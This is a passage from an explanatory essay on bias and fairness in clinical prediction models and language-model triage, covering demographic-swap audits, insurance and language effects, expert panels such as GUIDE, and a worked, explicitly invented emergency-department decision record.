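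Their remedy shows each copy a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and unlabelled. When all the copies could see one another's ratings, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%, which is a reduction in disagreement among the copies. The final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race, since every patient goes through the same five versions. Giving all five copies the unlabelled text also prevents the decision from depending on stated race, with almost no change in accuracy, and is much simpler. Using five versions may be useful where a note contains indirect clues to race that nobody can delete.

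Both remedies assume that race is irrelevant to triage. Nobody would show five copies of the model the same patient at ages 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 and have them agree on a compromise, because age affects what the right advice is.

Wang and colleagues argue that assigning extra urgency to Black patients takes limited emergency capacity from other patients and exposes Black patients to unnecessary tests, though it might seem harmless or even a useful correction for past neglect. A hospital with evidence that its nurses underrate Black patients' urgency could justify a correction, but it would want to choose the size itself.

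### Income, housing and sexuality

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger test with more labels. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mount Sinai's account of their *Nature Medicine* paper, reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income and advised no further testing more often for those labelled low-income. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

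These labels need separate judgements. The income result is hard to defend, because the same injury calls for the same scan whatever the patient earns. But cases labelled "homeless" were among those the models sent for urgent care more often, and some of that could be medically justified, because a doctor can't safely discharge a pneumonia patient who has nowhere to rest. A flip rate for "homeless" counts such changes together with those caused by prejudice.

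### Answers that change anyway

Language models often change an answer when somebody rewords the question without altering its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style cases, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than rewording would produce.

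This casts doubt on any flip rate reported without a comparison to neutral rewording. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding demographic details changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a test on dental X-rays, found that such details changed 14.1% of diagnoses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.4% by GPT-5.4. Unless a hospital knows how often a neutral rewording changes the same answers, it can't tell how many of these changes are due to demographics.

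The direction of the changes is more informative. Random instability should raise urgency about as often as it lowers it, but Llama made 99 changes in one direction and 11 in the other. The exact ratios are uncertain because Wang and colleagues reused the same 120 cases many times and reported no significance tests, but all five models changed urgency mostly in the same direction.

The result does not extend to every clinical task. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared 24 configurations of 17 models on written pain cases. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patient identities showed a statistically significant difference. The estimates for opioids were less precise, and the first of the paper's two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model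 mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

### Asking doctors which changes are justified

Testers can exclude cases where the patient detail being tested is medically relevant. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases involving pregnancy or conditions such as testicular and ovarian complaints before swapping the patients' gender.

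*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 50 new cases, written by clinicians, in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnostic process. Each model listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. In 58% to 78% of comparisons, at least one diagnosis appeared on only one of the two lists. Some of this difference must be random variation, because the lists differed more when the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random. They did not compare two lists for the same sex, which would have helped show how much of the difference was random. Some differences could also be correct, because a man and a woman may need the same first tests even though a diagnosis such as lupus is more likely in the woman.

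*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating justified changes from unjustified ones. The researchers altered the patient's gender or the tone of the writing, and asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Three doctors judged each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case, so none could notice the change. The researchers then kept only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. On these, the models' agreement with the doctors' original recommendations still fell by 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

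The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but that is largely because of how the researchers selected the cases. The drop in the models' accuracy is the useful result, though it reflects the combined effects of gender and tone. Tone often mattered more than gender in the full set of cases, where emotional or colloquial wording alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points. Gourabathina and colleagues also caution that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

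In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one line of context at a time to 352 children's emergency cases. They classed race, language, insurance, income and housing as details that should not affect urgency unless they alter the severity of the illness or the history available. They separately analysed details that may be clinically relevant, such as a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance call or danger at home.

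The exception for history matters in practice. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised the urgency of 17% of cases when a line was added saying that the family needed an interpreter, and 5% when the line said that they spoke English. A nurse might also be more cautious with a child whose parents can't explain what happened.

After the researchers trained that model further on triage cases, added details of all kinds changed 5% of its answers, down from 16%. It still responded to real symptoms, raising the urgency in every case when they added an active seizure. But adding danger at home raised the urgency in only 4% of cases, down from 33% before the extra training. That drop improves the model's flip rate, but it makes the model worse if a child who may be unsafe at home should be seen sooner.

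### Insurance and the cost of care

Insurance shows why a list of forbidden details is too crude. An uninsured patient with chest pain needs the same urgency rating and the same tests as an insured one, but would also benefit from hearing about the hospital's financial help. Someone therefore has to decide, for each detail, which parts of the answer may change. For an adult with chest pain, the hypothetical emergency department might decide as follows:

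| Detail changed | Urgency | Tests and treatment | Practical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black | Same | Same | Same |
| Aged 30 to aged 80 | Should change | Should change | May change |
| Private insurance to none | Same | Same first choice | Should cover costs and financial help |
| Speaks English to needs an interpreter | May rise if the history is incomplete | Same once the history is clear | Should arrange an interpreter |
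| Has a home to homeless | Same | May change if treatment relies on rest at home | Should change |

Long-term treatment is harder, because cost can determine whether a patient takes a drug. Suppose the best drug for a patient's diabetes costs $500 a month without insurance and an older one costs $10. A good answer includes the best drug whether or not the patient is insured. For an uninsured patient, it also includes the price, where to seek help paying it, and the older drug as a fallback. An answer that includes only the older drug lowers the standard of care without the patient being told.

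A tester can check this by comparing only the first-choice treatment in each answer. Comparing whole answers would penalise useful information about cost. The method by Poulain and colleagues would have the same drawback if somebody added insurance to its list, because it ranks answers higher when they are closer to one written for a patient with no stated insurance.

The evidence so far does not suggest that models consistently neglect uninsured patients. In the children's cases, Qwen2.5-7B lowered urgency in 18% of cases when told the child had commercial insurance and in 14% when told the child had none. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that one suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients. We can't judge whether that is good or bad because the answers don't include the reasons for transfer.

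### What a swapped word leaves out

Unlike test cases, real notes seldom include an explicit label for a patient's race, but the patient's name may suggest it. Developers train many models to be careful around explicit labels, so a model could pass a test that uses labels and fail one that uses names. Young and Matthews checked this by using two names for each combination of race and sex, and again found no difference that remained significant after correction. They recommend using several names per group because a single name also suggests age and class, and they cite research in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias.

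*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words. If people with less schooling or limited English write less like a textbook, they could get worse advice even from a model that isn't given their income or ethnicity.

A doctor's choice of words can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) finds that stigmatising language in medical notes skews models' decisions. If doctors write that Black patients "claim" to be in pain more often than white patients, a test that changes only the race label leaves the word "claim" in both versions. The test shows no difference, even though real Black patients still get worse advice.

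Medical history causes the same difficulty, since swapping an attribute leaves the patient's past tests, diagnoses and missed appointments unchanged. Young and Matthews describe an audit that checked triage decisions against what later happened to patients. Psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A team that tested only those last three would have missed these harmful changes.

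A hospital therefore also needs to compare error rates among its real patients, using the methods from earlier sections. Those comparisons include the effects of names, wording and history, though they can't show which of them caused a gap. Descriptor tests are better at isolating a cause, and a hospital can run them before it uses the model with any patients.

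## Who chooses the attributes and how the choice is recorded

A team can calculate who gains and who loses when a model is made to behave similarly across groups, but someone still has to decide whether to do so. In many of the studies described so far, the researchers who built the model decided. A hospital can consult more people, each of whom knows things the others don't.

Clinicians can judge whether a difference between groups is physiological, how doctors arrive at the diagnoses in the records, and how much harm a missed case does. In the invented emergency department, a nurse might know that staff often write "unwell" as the main complaint of a patient who speaks little English. A developer who saw only the data could take that entry as a sign of mild illness.

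Patients and affected communities know which harms matter to them. For example, the patient groups that responded to the liver scheme's review described years of illness that a count of deaths leaves out. Patients may also know why people avoid a clinic or leave part of a form blank.

Statisticians can work out whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, whether the risk estimates are right in each group, and how many patients a constraint would affect. Lawyers know which uses of an attribute are legal. Managers know whether the hospital has enough staff to see more patients if the model flags them.

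### A melanoma statistic the wrong way round

*Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that diagnoses skin disease from images. The paper argues that such models should use characteristics like skin type, race and sex instead of suppressing them. As one reason, the submitted version states that malignant melanoma is "20 times more common in African Americans compared to other groups".

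In fact, white people have the higher risk of melanoma. The review cited for this figure, *Ultraviolet radiation and skin cancer* (Narayanan, Saladi and Fox, 2010), puts the incidence at least 16 times higher in white people than in African Americans. The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer* (2025) gives a lifetime risk of about 3% for white Americans and 0.1% for Black Americans, a thirtyfold difference. The society's earlier figures did give a ratio of about 20, which *An overlooked risk for skin health* correctly reports as a higher risk for white people.

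The mistake doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which grouped patients by skin type or age. In the skin type experiment, parts of the network specialised in light or dark skin. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.490 to 0.522 for dark skin and from 0.449 to 0.486 for light skin. But a hospital team could ruin an accurate model if it believed the sentence. The model would flag far fewer Black patients than white patients for melanoma, and the team would see this as severe bias and might raise every Black patient's predicted risk.

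A dermatologist would probably have noticed the error at once, and would also know that the correct figure is no reason to ignore melanoma in Black patients. According to *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, doctors often diagnose it at a later stage in Black patients, who have poorer survival as a result. Although the low base rate is a reason not to flag equal shares of Black and white patients, the late diagnoses are a good reason to check the model's sensitivity on dark skin.

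Anyone who opened the cited review could have found this mistake, even without medical training. A team should check every factual reason for choosing an attribute against its source, including the reasons clinicians give.

### Fourteen experts and 31 statements on race

The GUIDE recommendations came from a panel of 14 experts who considered when a clinical model should use race. The panel met online five times, for two hours each, between November 2020 and November 2021 (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024, *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*). In a modified Delphi process, members rated draft statements anonymously, reviewed and discussed the ratings and comments, and voted again on revised wording.

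A statement passed if at least 75% of those voting agreed or strongly agreed. If all 14 members voted, 11 had to agree, so a statement could pass even if three members rejected it. The list grew from 7 statements to 31, and all 31 passed.

The GUIDE panel's advice depends on what the patient needs from the prediction. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy needs the most accurate estimate, because an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer can both harm him. For decisions like this, which GUIDE calls "non-polar", it recommends including race only if race reliably improves the prediction, can change some patients' decisions, and adds information that other available facts about the patient do not provide.

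A patient waiting for a scarce treatment benefits from a prediction that moves them up the queue, even if it is inaccurate. GUIDE calls this "polar", and recommends that the decision to include race depend mainly on whether doing so would reduce disparities. Developers should also estimate how using the model would distribute the treatment among racial groups. An American hospital that follows this advice now needs a lawyer to check it against the 2026 changes to Title VI.

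Members disagreed, especially about how to reduce bias when a doctor and patient decide together. Two principles from discrimination law conflicted. Anticlassification means decisions should not use race at all. Antisubordination means rules should not keep disadvantaged groups at a disadvantage, and following it can require using race.

Ladin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a diabetes model based on more than a million Americans with prediabetes. Suppose a clinic offers a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk. Black patients would make up 31% of that quarter if the model ignored race and 51% if it included race. Someone who puts anticlassification first could object to the model that includes race even though it predicts Black patients' risk better.

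The panel asks developers who consider using race to explain their reasons and the likely harms and benefits. It declined to rank the principles or to recommend removing race from every model. Ladin and colleagues accept that a different panel might have weighed these considerations differently, and that the conclusions may not apply outside the United States.

GUIDE is mainly about race as an input, but it also covers how to compare a model's performance between racial groups. It recommends the AUROC and calibration for this comparison because sensitivity varies with the base rate, as in the statin example. A team that follows GUIDE therefore has little reason to equalise sensitivity across ethnic groups when the risk estimates are right.

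### A hospital review and a model of postpartum depression

*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes how one American health system reviewed a model before putting it into use. The model estimates at childbirth who will develop postpartum depression, so that clinicians can offer education, lifestyle counselling or a referral to a social worker. The reviewers came from the system's academic hospitals, informatics staff, and legal and regulatory staff.

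The reviewers questioned the use of race as an input. They knew of racial disparities in care but saw no direct evidence that race causes postpartum depression. They also doubted that clinicians, who would see the main predictors behind each patient's score, would know how to interpret or act on race.

The researchers chose race as the protected attribute because women of colour face more barriers to care for postpartum depression. They compared white patients with everyone else and tried five ways of reducing bias. The table gives results for 8,007 deliveries in 2019 at a threshold of 30%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had a recorded diagnosis. The last two columns are calculated from the differences and ratios that the researchers published.

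| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | White patients flagged | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 95% | 48% | 29% | 12% |
| Race set to zero, no retraining | 96% | 54% | 22% | 14% |
| Race removed, model retrained | 94% | 70% | 18% | 9% |
| Training data reweighted (three versions) | 66–72% | 70–75% | 12–14% | 6–7% |

The researchers rejected the reweighted versions because they missed too many cases. They chose the retrained model, which had a higher net benefit than the version with race set to zero and also addressed the reviewers' objection to showing race to clinicians.

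That choice is reasonable if the recorded diagnoses are right, but they may not be. The hospital had diagnosed postpartum depression in about 14% of white patients and 7% of nonwhite patients, while a wider network of hospitals had almost equal rates in the two groups. The researchers cite a general rate of about one in seven. If that rate applied to the nonwhite patients, the hospital had missed more than half of their cases.

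If so, some of the "false alarms" that retraining removed were women who needed help. The version with race set to zero would have flagged about 137 of every 1,000 patients who were not white, compared with 90 for the retrained model. Since the researchers expected the offered help to do minimal harm, there was a good case for flagging more of these women. The researchers acknowledge that the chosen model could perpetuate underdiagnosis.

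The reviewers were well placed to predict how clinicians would interpret race on a screen, but the paper's description of the review mentions no patients. The reviewers could not tell from the records whether the hospital was missing depression in minority women. The hospital could check by giving a few hundred women without a diagnosis a standard depression questionnaire in their own language.

The exercise improved later reviews. The health system decided to focus less on whether a model contains sensitive attributes and more on gaps in its predictions and errors.

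### Naming the groups before testing the model

STANDING Together, an international project on health data, offers a way to choose which groups to examine. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them.

A team should start by naming "contextualised groups of interest", which are groups of patients who share characteristics with a known or suspected link to unequal health outcomes in the setting where the hospital will use the model. To find them, the team can read the research, analyse its data, and ask clinicians and people with experience of the condition. It should then report the model's performance in each group with the margin of error, state where it has too little data, and look for unexpected gaps in other groups.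 Naming groups in advance guards against the chance findings described earlier.

The project asks developers to document their reasons, methods and thresholds if they change a model to alter its performance across groups. But Alderman and colleagues don't endorse any fairness methods, because researchers still dispute their validity. A team can therefore use the recommendations to choose which attributes to audit, but will need other guidance to decide which ones to constrain.

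The breadth of participation is a strength, though numbers fell from 194 in the first online vote to 71 in the third. On average, 16% of participants were members of the public and 31% were computer or data scientists. The voting rules also affected which items stayed. In the online rounds, an item stayed unless 75% voted to exclude it, and none was removed. The final meeting of 26 people kept only items with at least 70% in favour and dropped three.

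Many hospitals buy their models, so they have to make these choices when they decide what to purchase. Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific leaders and supplies a pre-purchase equity checklist, criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a variable, and a simpler route for small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients. The criteria are one author's proposal from November 2026. Most of the paper's evidence concerns bias against Black patients, and Runquist acknowledges gaps in the evidence for other groups, so a hospital should be careful about applying the criteria to those groups.

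### What patients and doctors think

The GUIDE panel worried that using race could damage patients' trust, but knew of no direct evidence. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) later provided some in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a survey of 1,750 American adults, weighted to represent the country.

About 80% of respondents preferred their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. That second share was 29% among Black respondents and 30% among Hispanic respondents, compared with 17% among both white and Asian respondents. People with more reason to fear misuse of the information may be more wary of doctors using it.

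Only 8% of respondents were uncomfortable with a doctor using race after discussing how and why, compared with 31% if the doctor used it without asking. Just 9% remembered being told that race had played a part in their care. GUIDE recommends telling patients when a model uses race, and the survey suggests that most would accept it.

When asked about an algorithm for predicting cancer risk, 39% of respondents were uncomfortable with it using their income and 22% with it using their postcode, but only 9% with it using their race. Even fewer objected to age or sex. Teams that replace ethnicity with measures of deprivation, as earlier sections suggested for some models, may therefore face more objections from patients. Such measures may still be better medically, but the team will need to explain them to patients.

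The survey asked about information that doctors or algorithms use, so it can't show whether people would accept a fairness constraint that changes who gets treated. The wording also affected the answers. One in five wanted race excluded in general, but fewer than one in ten objected to its use in the cancer algorithm.

A hospital could also get different advice depending on which doctors it asks. *Is race medically relevant?* (2011) reports on focus groups with 50 white and 40 Black physicians in the United States. Both groups considered the patient's medical information most important, but they differed on the relevance of race, which the white physicians saw as relatively unimportant for treatment decisions.

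Many doctors also don't know what inputs their tools use. In *Feasibility of an Interactive, Iterative Zoom-Based Anti-Racism Course for Academic Neurology Faculty*, a small group of neurologists correctly identified whether medical algorithms included race 25% of the time on average before the course and 48% afterwards. A team that wants clinicians' advice on a model should first show them its inputs and a few worked cases.

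### Should experts decide?

The case for leaving the choice to experts is that mistakes about medicine or statistics can kill people. Someone who doesn't know that heart attacks are more common with age might take statins away from older people to equalise error rates. Most patients don't want to study calibration plots, and a hospital can't hold a public meeting about every threshold.

One difficulty is that experts disagree. The GUIDE panel spent a year on race alone, and some of its members may still have opposed individual statements. This is a weak reason to exclude experts, though, because non-experts disagree too. Anonymous voting makes it easier for junior members to contradict senior ones, and a hospital can publish the minority's reasons with its decision.

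Experts may also share the bias that the team is trying to correct. Doctors who miss postpartum depression in minority women might tell a review group that the low recorded rates look right. Adding more doctors from the same hospital would not help much, but adding reviewers who have had a diagnosis missed would. So would evidence from outside the records, such as a questionnaire for undiagnosed patients.

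The objection about authority is harder to answer. Suppose the emergency department can run its model in two ways. One would prevent ten deaths a year, one of them among patients who need an interpreter. The other would prevent nine, four of them among those patients. Doctors and statisticians can check the numbers, but they aren't trained to judge whether a more equal result is worth one more death.

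Giving the decision to patients does not solve this either. Patients who can attend meetings may have more time and money than those who can't, and two or three people can't represent everyone. A simple vote could also override the people most affected. In the survey by Diao and colleagues, a national majority would keep race in medical decisions, but nearly a third of Black and Hispanic respondents would leave it out.

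The best arrangement separates the facts from the trade-offs. Clinicians and statisticians should establish why the groups differ and what each option would do, and should be able to rule out any option that rests on a false claim or harms every group. A committee that includes patients and answers to the hospital's board should then choose among the remaining options and publish its reasons. For scarce treatments, GUIDE similarly treats accurate prediction and fair allocation as separate tasks that need different expertise, and recommends involving the people affected when principles conflict. Ladin and colleagues add that the decision should be open to revision and appeal.

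When every patient needs only an accurate estimate, as with the prostate biopsy, the choice involves fewer trade-offs. Clinicians and statisticians can then make most of the decision, provided patients know what information the model uses.

### A decision record for the emergency department

A written record lets somebody who missed the meeting see what the team decided and why. It should fit on one page so that people will read it when the model needs changing.

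Suppose the hospital has now asked every patient about language for a year. Patients needed an interpreter in 4,000 of its 40,000 visits, and 120 of those 4,000 ended in death or intensive care within 48 hours. Of the other 36,000 visits, 1,080 ended the same way. All the figures in the record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Nurses see patients first if their predicted risk of death or intensive care within 48 hours is 6% or more. |
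| Candidates | Age, sex, race and ethnicity, skin tone, language, disability (including severe mental illness), pregnancy and insurance type. We dropped marital status because nobody could give a reason for it. |
| Gap | The model flags 78 of 120 events (65%) among patients who need an interpreter and 864 of 1,080 (80%) among everyone else. |
| Reason the groups differ | Nurses often record a vague complaint when no interpreter is present, so the score is too low. Of 162 such patients who scored just under 6%, 12 (7%) had an event. |
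| Constrained | Need for an interpreter. We will recalibrate these patients' scores to reach a sensitivity of at least 75%, without raising the threshold for anyone else. Our lawyer has approved this, because language overlaps with national origin. |
| Audited | Sex, race and ethnicity, disability, pregnancy, insurance type within age bands, and older patients who need an interpreter. We will study skin tone in a sample of patients who have arterial blood tests. |
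| Left alone | Age. Sensitivity differs between age bands, but the risk estimates are right in all of them. |
| Expected change in treatment | Nurses will see 162 more patients first each year, or about three a week. Some other patients will wait longer. |
| Expected change in deaths | About one fewer a year, possibly none. We expect 4 of the 12 extra patients with events to die under current care, and our doctors guess that earlier treatment would save one of them. |
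| Dissent | The statistician thinks 12 events are too few, because the true risk could be as low as 4%, which is below the threshold. One patient member also wanted a minimum sensitivity for uninsured patients. The majority preferred to telephone uninsured patients after discharge first, to find out how many events the records miss. |
| Trigger for review | The model flags fewer than 80 of the next 120 events among patients who need an interpreter; average waits for unflagged patients rise by five minutes; or the model, the law or the interpreter service changes. We will review the decision after 12 months in any case. |
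| Person responsible | The head of emergency nursing, who can suspend the model. |

The trigger of 80 flagged events out of 120 is a sensitivity of 67%. It is deliberately lower than the 75% target because, with so few events, a model that truly met the target would still fall below 75% by chance in nearly half of all years. That model would flag fewer than 80 events in only about 2% of years.

The hospital should also try to fix the cause by getting an interpreter to the triage desk sooner, by telephone if necessary. If the recorded complaints improve, the recalibrated scores may become too high, so a change in the interpreter service is one of the triggers.

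A second year of data will help settle the statistician's objection, but the reviewers can't simply count events among the newly flagged patients. Nurses will have seen those patients sooner, and earlier treatment may have kept some of them out of intensive care. A fall in events could therefore mean that the original estimate was too high or that the change worked. To help distinguish these explanations, the reviewers should also look at how ill the patients were when a nurse first examined them.
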